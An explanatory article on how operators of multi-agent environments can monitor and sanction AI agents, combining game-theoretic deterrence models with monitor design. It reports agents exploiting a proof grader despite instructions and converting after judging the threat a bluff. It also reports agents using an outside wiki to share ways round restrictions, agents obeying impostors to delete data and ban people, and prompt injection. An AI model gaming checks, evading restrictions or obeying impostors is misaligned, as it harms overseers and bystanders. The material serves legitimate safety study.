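# Institutions that monitor and sanction AI agents in multi-agent systems

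## Why can AI agents not protect themselves, and what does an institution add?

An institution is a set of rules, along with the roles and procedures for detecting violations and imposing consequences. A stock exchange, for example, has a rulebook, staff who watch the trading, and the power to fine or expel members. Some AI researchers now propose similar institutions for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by sending messages and using tools. An agent can answer email, run code, search files and place orders with little human attention to each step. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and on whose behalf it acts.

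Agents from different deployers increasingly meet in shared environments such as message boards, marketplaces and code repositories. Each environment has an operator, who runs it and can admit or exclude agents. These environments can grow quickly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening.

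A norm is a rule about how agents in a shared environment may behave, for example that no agent may pose as another. Stating a norm does not enforce it, so an institution adds monitoring and sanctions. In monitoring, a person or a program reads the communication records (the stored messages between agents, with sender, receiver, time and any linked tool calls) and flags likely violations. Sanctions are the consequences of a violation for the agent or its deployer. An obvious sanction for software is exclusion, in which the operator can temporarily or permanently revoke the credential (a digital proof of identity or permission) that the agent must present whenever it uses the environment.

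Institutions that monitor and sanction AI agents would be unnecessary if agents could protect themselves. A deployer can instruct an agent to check what others tell it, refuse improper requests and avoid cheats. Two studies from 2026 give fairly concrete evidence of how well such instructions work.

### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

On September 3, 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues. A swarm here is a large group of agents working on a common task. The researchers wanted to see how such a group collaborates. They did not set out to test whether the agents would cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

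The researchers ran 100 agents on Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave them 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that the set ranged from simple problems through hard classical theorems to unsolved conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and an automated grader accepted or rejected each submission. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages, a shared library, and a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances. The system added every accepted proof to the library for all agents to read.

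Every agent's instructions included the norm that proofs must be mathematically genuine. They also set out a sanction, at least on paper, warning that the organisers would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give such a submission "zero credit". The grader was the only monitor. The case is simpler than most because Google DeepMind was both deployer and operator, so the agents did not belong to rival companies and one organisation could have changed any rule at any time.

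The run started at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 of the 71 problems. Around then, an agent named prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let a worthless proof pass. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm got the remaining 34 problems marked as solved, including open conjectures.

Cheating spread mainly through the library. Agents that opened it to study good technique found fraudulent files that had been accepted and worked out how they had passed. Some then recorded the method in their own reference files. The method also spread through private messages. The scoring rule made matters worse because each problem closed permanently once any agent had a proof accepted. Cheating agents were faster than honest ones, so they also left them fewer problems to solve.

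Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups by what they did. Exploiters, 9% of the swarm, used the flaw despite their instructions. Converts, 5%, held back at first and then cheated too. Whistleblowers, 24%, refused to cheat and acted against those who did. The remaining 62% never noticed anything and kept working on hard proofs until none were left.

The converts are the most useful of these for designing an institution, because their written reasoning records what changed. One had seen other agents submit false proofs without consequence and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others had repeatedly lost problems they were working on honestly to agents that spent a fraction of the effort. Agents could check the warning about zero credit like any other factual claim, and the evidence in the library contradicted it. A threat of this sort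 may do harm once agents realize it is empty, because they also learn that nobody is watching.

### What the whistleblowers tried

Nobody had asked any agent to police the others, but the whistleblowers did so in various ways. Prover-beta audited the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three other agents: "That's why you can't understand their math, there is no math!" It filed formal reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until the organisers had restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in its own test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the bug and left the simulation. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including whistleblowers and even converts who had already cheated, submitted technical proposals for repairing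 the grader.

None of it stopped the exploit. The agents complained through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers, but no one read the messages until the researchers went through them after the run. The agents also "lacked operational enforcement tools", in the paper's words, which Clark quotes. They could not dispute another agent's claim to a proof, remove a fraudulent file from the library, or penalise whoever had put it there.

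The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats, 24% to 14%, so the problem was not a shortage of honest agents. A larger share of them would have sent more complaints to the same channel, which nobody read.

Someone with authority who read the reports could have suspended the library entries and cut the main route by which the method spread. A power to cancel credit and reopen problems would have removed the gain from cheating, and with it the pressure that led the converts to cheat. Both interventions would have had to happen within minutes, which practically rules out a human who reviews complaints the next morning. These are inferences, because the study does not include a comparison run with a staffed complaint channel or working penalties. Finding out whether agents behave better under real enforcement takes separate experiments.

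A stricter grader would have stopped this particular trick. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) relays the researchers' description of the grader as a lightweight check that did not fully establish whether a proof proved the intended statement. But Paglieri and colleagues do not think fixing the grader solves the problem. They expect agents to keep looking for new flaws after each repair, with the advantage of speed and persistence. Mathematics is also close to the easiest case for automatic checking. If one agent sells another a market analysis, or promises to keep a file confidential, no program can certify that it dealt honestly.

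The researchers favour a remedy from Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without ruining them. On this view the shared library is a commons, a resource that every member draws on and any member can spoil. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the paper proposes two of Ostrom's ideas: graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, and collective-choice rules, which let those bound by the rules help make them. The researchers also want operators to offer agents attractive communication channels that people can monitor, because the board, messages and library that spread the exploit also let a quarter of the swarm find it and object to it.

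Depriving agents of channels may not even stop them from communicating. Clark describes an incident in mid-June 2026 in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They still found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, and used some 18,000 posts there to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. If an operator closes the official channel, agents can have the same conversation somewhere the operator keeps no record of it.

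The DeepMind case study covers only one environment, although The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred across independent runs. Also, prover-phi wrote that it guessed the organisers had planted the open problems to test for exploitation, so at least one of the whistleblowers may have acted as it did because it thought it was being tested.

### Strangers and false names

In the DeepMind run, every agent was who it appeared to be, and no outsider was trying to manipulate it. Shapira and colleagues studied agents in a setting where neither condition held. Their six agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine, and the agents used email and the chat service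 Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to break them. Each agent had a human in the deployer's role, whom the researchers call its owner. They call everyone else a non-owner, with no authority over the agent.

Shapira and colleagues show that certain failures can happen in a realistic setting. They were looking for single convincing counterexamples and did not try to measure how often agents fail.

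One of these failures was obeying strangers. Non-owners asked Doug and Mira to list directories, create and transfer files, and reveal file contents, and the agents complied with most requests, even those that had no evident purpose and did not benefit the owner. They tended to refuse only requests that looked obviously suspicious. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got Ash to give him a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when asked for the emails themselves, it returned the one containing the number, unredacted.

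The impersonation case shows more exactly where the weakness lies. Ash had grown wary of a researcher who kept asking for other people's information, and had told him to take such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected the impersonation because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Neither the conversation history nor Ash's suspicion carried over, and Ash accepted him as Chris because of his name and tone. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and record of dealings with people. It also took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

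The obvious fix is to write the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions. Shapira and colleagues think this would partly work on Discord, but point out that it depends on that platform. An agent that moves between services will often have no stable user ID to check.

In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira posing as their owner, Andy, and claimed that an impostor had captured Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to go along with it, but they checked the claim by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy. This check was worthless because anyone who had stolen the account would also have said yes. The agents then treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same check.

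Even an agent that judges a situation correctly may be unable to act on its judgement. Under pressure from an aggrieved researcher, the agent Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it had no mute function and answered again whenever somebody new addressed it.

Giving agents powers of their own is also risky, because an agent that anyone can talk into a sanction endangers every innocent party it can reach. In the study, Ash could remove members from a Discord server. A researcher persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for the server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and he later added a table of banned members with invented offences. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people, including some of the study's own researchers. In a follow-up after the two weeks, another researcher posed as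 Chris and told Ash that a named person was planning violence, and Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts.

Agents do sometimes protect themselves. One agent refused to pass a malicious broadcast on to other agents, despite more than 14 reworded and disguised attempts to get it to do so. In another case, an agent named Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, which had already complied, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Their cooperation depended on having the same owner, a shared channel and no reason to doubt each other. Agents of competing deployers start without these advantages.

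### Why self-protection fails in general

Better software will fix some of these failures. Four difficulties seem more likely to persist, because they come mainly from a single agent having to deal with strangers and only partly from the quality of its model.

The messages an agent receives are weak evidence of who sent them or whether their contents are true. To verify a claim, the agent needs something outside the conversation, such as a register of identities, a log that the other side cannot edit, or a third party that both sides trust. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often could not reach any trusted third party outside the platform. An agent could in principle keep its own records on everyone it deals with, but a counterpart that changed its name or channel would appear to have no history.

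An agent can be manipulated through the messages it must read to do its job. A language model takes in its deployer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable internal mark to separate commands from information. Text that exploits this by posing as an instruction is called prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug, and they observe that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most coercively. More vigilance has limited benefit, because an agent has to read a suspicious message before it can judge it.

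People and firms keep many bargains without any authority over them because a cheat loses the victim's future business. This works when the two expect to deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise each other. Agents that meet for a single task, or that can return under a new name, escape this penalty. This happened on a small scale in the DeepMind run, where an honest agent had no later round in which to refuse to work with prover-theta after the last problem closed. Anthropic has noted a related weakness in agents' capabilities. Agents work well with other agents that they can call like a tool, with a defined input and output, but stumble when they have to treat other agents as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals.

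Lastly, most agents cannot penalize an offender. They can refuse, complain, warn others or leave. Prover-rho did all four, but the agents that cheated kept their credit. Refusal hurts an offender only if the offender needs that particular agent, which it rarely does when there are a hundred or a million others.

Agents also have an incentive to leave policing to others, because auditing takes computation and time while the benefit goes to everyone. An agent in a race for problems falls behind if it stops to check the library, and the agents that never checked gain just as much if the cheating stops. It is encouraging that 24% of the DeepMind swarm did the policing anyway, but their model's training presumably had a good deal to do with it, and a deployer who cares only about results could instruct an agent not to do it.

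A group of agents can behave badly even if each agent behaves well on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that many safety properties do not carry over from members to the group, and that a group can have a dangerous capability that none of its members has. A deployer who tests one agent thoroughly on its own therefore learns rather little about how it will behave among other agents.

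An institution adds an operator with powers that individual agents lack. The operator can see the records of many dealings at once, while each agent sees only its own. It can tie an agent's conduct to a lasting identity, so that what the agent does in one channel affects how it is treated in the next. It also controls access to the environment, which every agent there needs, so it can shut an offender out of all future dealings there and not just one. The operator has to calculate how much an agent must stand to lose before honesty becomes the better choice. If its monitoring program is itself a language model, that program can still be fooled by text written by the agents it judges.

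### Making a violation impossible, or punishing it afterwards

Computer scientists were working on rules for software agents long before language models. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) describe the field of multi-agent systems, which has foundations in game theory, its own programming platforms such as Jason and JADE, and a literature on norms and social organisation. They worry that builders of language-model agents are "reinventing the wheel". The worry is fair when it comes to norms, because researchers in the older field drew a distinction that clarifies much of the present discussion.

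A designer who wants agents to follow a norm can build the environment so that no agent can break it, which researchers call regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, where agents can still break the norm but the institution detects violations and responds to them. For example, a ticket barrier regiments the norm that passengers must pay, while a tram system with open doors enforces it through inspectors and fines. The barrier needs no inspectors or appeals office, but it works only where a machine can recognise a violation as it happens, and it also stops passengers who have a good excuse for not paying. Inspectors can use judgement, but they miss some violations and sometimes fine the wrong person.

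Electronic institutions were the most ambitious attempt at regimentation. A group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed them from the 1990s onward, using a Spanish fish auction as the model case. The designer of an electronic institution specifies the roles (buyer, seller, auctioneer), the scenes that make up the activity (registration, the auction itself, the settling of accounts), the messages each role may send at each point in a scene, and how an agent may move from one scene to the next. Anyone can supply an agent, and it can have any internal design. The institution deals only with the messages agents send.

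Middleware called AMELI then put such a specification into operation, as a layer of programs between the participating agents and the environment. AMELI assigned each agent that joined a program called a governor, and the agent could communicate with the others only through its governor. The governor checked each message against the specification and passed it on only if the agent's role had the right to send it in that scene and at that stage. If a buyer bids after a round closes, for example, the bid never reaches the auctioneer, so the buyer is not punished for it. Other programs managed the individual scenes, the movement between them, and admission to the institution.

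This worked because the messages were formal. A bid was a data structure with a few fields, and the designer could list every legitimate move in advance. Language-model agents mostly write to one another in ordinary prose, and Bădică and colleagues point out that prose brings back the ambiguity that the older formal languages were meant to remove. A governor can check that an agent is allowed to send a message to a given recipient, but it can't look up whether the message is a lie, a veiled threat or an offer to fix prices.

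The DeepMind grader was an attempt at regimentation. It was supposed to make it impossible for a false proof to earn credit, but when it failed, the only safeguard left was an unenforced sentence in the instructions. By contrast, regimentation works well against the kind of forged identity that fooled Ash, because a program can verify a cryptographic credential, while a language model cannot verify a display name. A sensible operator would use regimentation for whatever a machine can check immediately, such as who may enter, which tools an agent may call and how much it may spend, and keep enforcement for conduct that somebody has to read and interpret.

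Exclusion is partly enforcement and partly prevention. It is enforcement because someone decides to exclude an agent after judging from the records that it broke a rule, and the prospect of exclusion may deter other agents. Once the operator has revoked the agent's credential, the environment stops accepting its requests, as AMELI's governors stopped a late bid. This prevents the agent from doing further harm there under that credential, whether or not the threat of exclusion ever influenced its behaviour.

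## When is the threat of losing access enough to keep an agent honest?

Exclusion deters an agent only if the agent expects to lose more from being excluded than it gains from cheating. Economists worked out this trade-off for merchants, villagers and firms, and the simplest version has two traders.

Each trader can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim takes a loss. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, so traders who meet only once will cheat, even though both would do better if both were honest.

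Now suppose the traders meet repeatedly, and each permanently refuses to deal with a partner who has cheated it. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. A trader who cheats gains an extra α − 1 now but loses all later rounds, which are worth δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the later rounds are worth 9, so a trader would stay honest even if cheating earned nine times as much as honesty. At δ = 0.5 they are worth only 1, so a trader would gain by cheating if it earned more than twice as much as honesty.

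### When partners keep changing

Personal retaliation fails once the victim is unlikely to meet the cheat again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that the obstacle is a lack of information. If all traders know how the others behaved in the last round, the cheat's next partner can punish it on the victim's behalf, and traders stay honest however they are matched, as long as the discount factor δ is high enough. If traders know only their own dealings, and nothing they do can affect a future partner, every trader cheats at every opportunity.

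*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a finite community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience, because what a trader does can eventually affect how others treat it. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that this works through contagion, in which a player who meets a cheat responds by cheating all future partners, who do the same in turn. The cheating eventually reaches the player who started it, so a patient player will not start it.

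This is an alarming way to run a marketplace, since one violation eventually ends cooperation for everybody. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) presents a less fragile version that survives small amounts of random error. But Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, doubts that contagion can work in large groups. One problem is that contagion takes time to spread. The number of infected players can at most double each round, so contagion needs at least ten rounds to reach a thousand players and twenty to reach a million. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a loss twenty rounds away counts for about an eighth as much as an immediate one.

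Players who always cheat are a worse problem than random errors. Wolitzky reports that if each player has even a tiny fixed chance of being such a cheat, average earnings in a large enough anonymous population fall almost to what they would be if everyone cheated, no matter how patient the others are. The same happens when players recognise one another but each pair rarely meets. An open environment for AI agents will surely contain some that always cheat, through bugs or by design, so contagion is a poor model for it. In Wolitzky's account, cooperation becomes possible again if partners can tell each other what they know about everyone else, because the amount of information then grows with the population.

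Kandori's other main result is that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label "such as reputation, membership, or licence" and the community updates the labels systematically. A credential that an operator can revoke is a label of this kind.

There is a good argument for excluding cheats rather than retaliating in kind. Wolitzky notes that when a record shows only what a player did, others cannot tell whether the player cheated an honest partner or retaliated against a known cheat, so players who retaliate damage their own records. Refusing to deal avoids this confusion, because nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner they expect to be honest.

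### The law merchant

Someone has to keep the labels up to date. Milgrom and colleagues modelled an institution that did so, inspired by the private judges who settled disputes among medieval merchants. The term "law merchant" refers both to the merchants' commercial code and, in the model, to the judge who applies it. The judge has no police and cannot seize the goods of a trader who has gone home.

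Before a deal, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask the law merchant whether the other has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade, honestly or not. Afterwards either may complain, at a cost C, but only if he queried the law merchant beforehand. If the law merchant finds that one party cheated an honest partner, he awards the victim damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judgment goes on his permanent record, and the law merchant reports it to anyone who asks.

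Every step costs somebody something, so the system works only if each person has a reason of his own to take part:

- Traders query because a trader who has not queried cannot complain, and his partner, knowing this, will cheat him. The fee must be smaller than the profit from an honest deal.
- Victims complain if the damages exceed the cost of complaining.
- Cheats pay because an unpaid judgment ends their honest trade for good. The damages must therefore cost less than all their future trade is worth, or they will simply leave.
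- Traders deal honestly if paying damages would cost them at least as much as they gain by cheating.

The damages therefore have to be large enough to deter cheating and cover the cost of a complaint, but small enough that the cheat still pays them. Milgrom and colleagues show that this is possible even in a fairly extreme example. Cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any settlement is lost in transfer. Honesty is still an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.9. Nobody then cheats or complains, so the only running cost is the query fee.

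In an extension of the model, a corrupt judge threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader bribes him. Traders can resist if they expect one payment to bring further demands, because the judge loses his fees when customers stay away. Milgrom and colleagues consider it harder to prevent a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real judgment.

Historians dispute the medieval example. Milgrom and colleagues linked their model to the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. This undermines the claim that the fairs prospered without public courts, but it leaves the logic of the model intact. The operator of an agent environment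 has more in common with those authorities than with private judges, because it controls who gets in. Milgrom and colleagues note that merchants could enter the fairs only if they were in good standing, which made individual queries unnecessary. A service can do the same for agents by checking a credential on every request.

### The condition for compliance

The law merchant catches every cheat about whom a victim complains. A monitoring program will miss some, so the calculation needs a probability of detection. Suppose an agent earns v per period with access to the environment and w per period without it, and can gain g once by cheating. If it cheats, the institution catches it with probability q and permanently excludes it starting in the next period.

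An agent that always complies earns v/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats once, it gets v + g in the current period. From the next period on it earns w with probability q and v with probability 1 − q. The expected cost of cheating is therefore the chance of getting caught multiplied by the discounted value of everything the agent would lose. The agent complies if

g ≤ qδ(v − w)/(1 − δ).

With v = 10, w = 2 and δ = 0.9, an excluded agent loses 8 per period, or 72 in total after discounting. If the institution detects violations with probability q = 0.25, the expected loss from cheating is 18, which is enough to deter a violation that gains the agent 15. If q falls to 0.1, the expected loss is only 7.2, and the agent cheats. To deter this violation, the institution has to catch at least 21% of violations.

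The law merchant's condition for honest trade is a special case, with q = 1, v = 1 − Q and w = 0. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for AI agents, working out how likely further rounds must be for cooperation to hold in several games. In one game, a seller can pass off poor goods as good ones. The seller earns 3 per honest sale, 4 for a dishonest one, and nothing after the buyer stops buying. Since the buyer always notices, the seller stays honest if δ is at least 0.25.

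The table gives the largest gain that the institution can deter when one number in the first example changes.

| Case | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| Base case (q = 0.25, w = 2, δ = 0.9, permanent exclusion) | 18 |
| Detection falls to q = 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Exclusion lasts only ten periods | 11.7 |
| The agent can earn w = 6 elsewhere | 9 |
| The future counts for less, δ = 0.5 | 2 |

An operator can change most of these quantities. It can read more records or read them better, which raises q. It can exclude offenders faster, since each period of delay multiplies the bound by δ. It can also increase the loss by making access more valuable or excluding agents for longer.

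Outside options are harder to control. Milgrom and colleagues observe that smaller fairs competing with Champagne would have attracted merchants who cheated someone and then returned to Champagne, where they were still welcome. An agent that can move to a rival marketplace has a high w, and one that can return under a new name loses almost nothing by being excluded. Operators could lower w by sharing their exclusion lists, but an agent wrongly listed by one operator could then be excluded by the others too.

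The threat of losing access is weakest against an agent with no future in the environment. If a deployer starts an agent for one task and deletes it afterwards, δ is close to zero, and so is the bound, even with perfect detection. It would help if the deployer paid a deposit in advance and forfeited it as soon as the operator detected a violation. The bound would then rise by q times the deposit, whatever δ is. With q = 0.25 and δ = 0, deterring a gain of 15 takes a deposit of 60. A deposit also solves the law merchant's problem of cheats who refuse to pay, because the operator already has the money.

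The condition is stricter when gains vary and when the institution sometimes punishes honest agents. An agent can behave well for months and then cheat when a large enough opportunity comes along, so the inequality has to hold for the largest gain on offer, not just the average one. False positives weaken deterrence because an honest agent that expects to lose its access eventually anyway has less to protect. If the institution wrongly excludes a compliant agent with probability 0.02 per period, the bound in the base case falls from 18 to about 14, and the threat no longer deters cheating for a gain of 15. An operator that raises q by flagging messages more freely may therefore lose part of the benefit to additional false positives.

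### What happens when monitoring is expensive

So far q could be set at any level, but reading records takes computing power and staff. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, study what happens when checking uses resources. They define trust as reduced monitoring, which means no longer checking everything a partner does. This definition suits AI agents because an observer can count checks without knowing anything about an agent's inner workings.

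The model pairs players for repeated games of about 50 rounds. Checking whether a partner cooperated reduces a player's payoff by ε. Of the five strategies, two ignore the partner and either always cooperate or always defect. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every round. The trusting strategy starts as tit-for-tat, but once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, it cooperates every round and checks only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for good. The last strategy exploits this trust by cooperating until it reaches the margin, then always defecting. In a simulated population of 100, players tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs.

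The trusting strategy evolved and stayed common despite the exploiters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it was the most successful strategy at intermediate monitoring costs, which were already too high for tit-for-tat. At high costs, always cheating became the most common strategy, but cooperation was still more common when trust-based strategies were available. Trust mattered much less in Stag Hunt games, where cheating a cooperative partner brings no gain, and unconditional cooperators, who had no monitoring costs, took over.

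Checking only occasionally also made cooperation more tolerant of mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into mutual retaliation after one accidental defection, while a trusting player often misses such a defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2–3% of their moves.

However, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell when Perret and colleagues lowered p from 0.25 to 0.04. Their payoff formula may explain the drop, since an exploiter can expect about 4 profitable rounds before it is caught when p is 0.25 and about 21 when p is 0.04. An operator that watches newcomers closely and then relaxes faces the same danger. In the worked example, cutting detection to 0.04 for established agents would lower the bound from 18 to 2.9. It seems wiser to check trusted agents less often, but still often enough that no likely gain exceeds the bound.

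Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to scheming, in which an AI system appears to share human goals while people watch it closely and pursues other goals once they stop. They suggest fitting the model to real experiments on AI oversight, but have not done so. The players in their model monitor each other, without a shared institution. The model fixes the trust margin and the rate of checking in advance, and a player that has lost trust can never regain it. The model supports the general case for checking less often once an agent has a good record, but an operator cannot use it to choose a rate.

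### Does the agent value its future access?

This assumes that the agent prefers earning v to earning w and acts accordingly. People seem to respond to the prospect of future dealings. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory and found that a chance of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism. It is less clear that language models respond the same way.

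*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which the chance of the game ending after each round was 10%, 25% or, in a stress test, 75%. Google's Gemini models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. After successfully cheating a partner, they returned to cooperation 20.2% of the time at the 10% setting and 12.8% at the 25% setting, and at 75% they always cheated. OpenAI's models instead became more forgiving as the game became more likely to end, and they ended up cooperating unconditionally. The prospect of future dealings can't have kept them honest, so a threat to take those dealings away might have added little.

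Other results also conflict. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decided whether to help one another under discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more at higher discount factors, which give future rounds more weight, and the effect was strongest in models built for step-by-step reasoning. But *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation-based mechanisms worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Its models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. Given these conflicts, the formula may not reliably predict how a given model will behave at a particular value of δ.

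These games also assume that the agent cares about future payoffs. A deployed agent may have no stake in anything after its current task. It may also not know q or v, in which case it can only go by what it observes, as the converts in the DeepMind run did.

The deployer usually does have a future in the environment. It collects the earnings v, and gets only w if its agents lose access. It is also the party that can change an agent's instructions, switch to another model or supervise more closely. For a company that runs thousands of short-lived agents, δ may be close to 1 even though it is close to 0 for each agent. If exclusion applies to all of the company's agents, the compliance condition can hold for the company even when it fails for each agent.

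A deployer that is deterred from cheating must also control its agents, and instructions alone may not be enough, as the DeepMind run showed. Even if it gains nothing from cheating, it may be tempted to save money on supervision. In the formula, g is then the money it saves, and q is the chance that lax supervision leads to a violation that the institution catches. If supervision is expensive and violations are rare, even an honest deployer may accept the risk.

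## What can a monitoring program learn from agents' messages?

The threat of exclusion weakens as q, the chance that the institution detects a violation, falls. In an environment with thousands of agents, q depends mostly on the monitoring program, which is often itself a language model. Its designer has to decide where to place it in the system, what information it receives, which records it reads closely, how it compares them with the norms, and what happens after it flags a record.

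### Where the program sits and what it receives

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes three basic positions for a monitoring program, or sentinel. It can run beside each agent and inspect the messages that agent sends and receives, much as AMELI's governors did. It can sit at a gateway through which all messages pass. Or it can listen to the shared channel, for example by receiving a copy of every message from the broker, the program that relays messages between agents.

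A monitor beside an agent or at a gateway can hold a message back. Monitors beside each agent add little delay, but the operator has to run one for every agent. A gateway applies the same rules to every agent, but it can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, all communication may stop. A listener adds no delay, but it flags a message only after the recipient has it. Gosmar and Dahl suggest combining the positions, so that the operator blocks the worst messages at once and studies the rest afterwards.

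When the agents belong to different deployers, the monitor's position also determines who controls it. A monitor that runs beside an agent on the deployer's machine is controlled by the party it is supposed to watch. An operator is better off monitoring from a gateway or broker that it runs itself, although it can then read everyone's messages, which reduces their privacy.

A monitoring program needs logs of what happened as well as the text of the messages. An agent can promise to keep a file confidential and then send it to someone, and the sending will appear only in a record of its tool calls. A correct answer doesn't prove that the rules were followed, either. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) opens with a run that produced the correct answer but violated the system's admission rule, and the violation was visible only in the admission log.

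In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) record three kinds of events for each agent: the operations it carries out, its written reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanges with outside resources. A company that monitors its own agents can collect all three. The operator of a shared environment usually can't, because a visiting agent's reasoning stays with its deployer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker was an outside agent, and the monitor could see only its messages.

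### Choosing what to read

A language model could read every record, but this gets expensive when hundreds of agents each produce dozens of records within seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the work in two. A cheap program called the gate applies fixed rules to each action an agent is about to take. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain type of shell command, while others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then trying to send something out.

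When a rule fires, a language model called the auditor reads the agent's task and its most recent records. The auditor returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the supporting records. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones are enough to flag the agent. The system then blocks the pending action, terminates the agent and saves the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

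Nobody wrote the gate's rules by hand. Another language model proposed changes to the rules and to the auditor's instructions over five rounds, after looking at the monitor's mistakes on a set of practice runs. The system accepted a change only if it raised the score

J = TPR − FPR − λC/C₀.

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless runs that it flags. C is the average cost of auditing a run, and C₀ is that cost under the starting rules. Zhang and colleagues set λ, the weight on cost, to 0.1. An operator more concerned about false accusations could give FPR a larger weight.

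The main test replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press an agent to do something unsafe. The test set had 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate with the starting rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
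| Gate with the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved gate used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit and caught about nine percentage points fewer of the unsafe runs. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the gated audit missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks logged by number, without the button's text, so no rule could have recognised them. In the other five, the auditor looked at the relevant actions but was too lenient.

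The false-positive rate is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because improving the rules doubled it from 12.1% to 24.2% on a separate set of validation runs. Some detections also didn't reflect the auditor's judgement. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process a record because of its harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag, and 14 of the improved gate's 59 detections were based only on refusals. The word "silently" in a request to take screenshots triggered one refusal. Without the refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Blocking an action after a refusal is sensible, but a refusal is poor evidence for a sanction because an innocent agent might only have received or quoted the content that triggered it.

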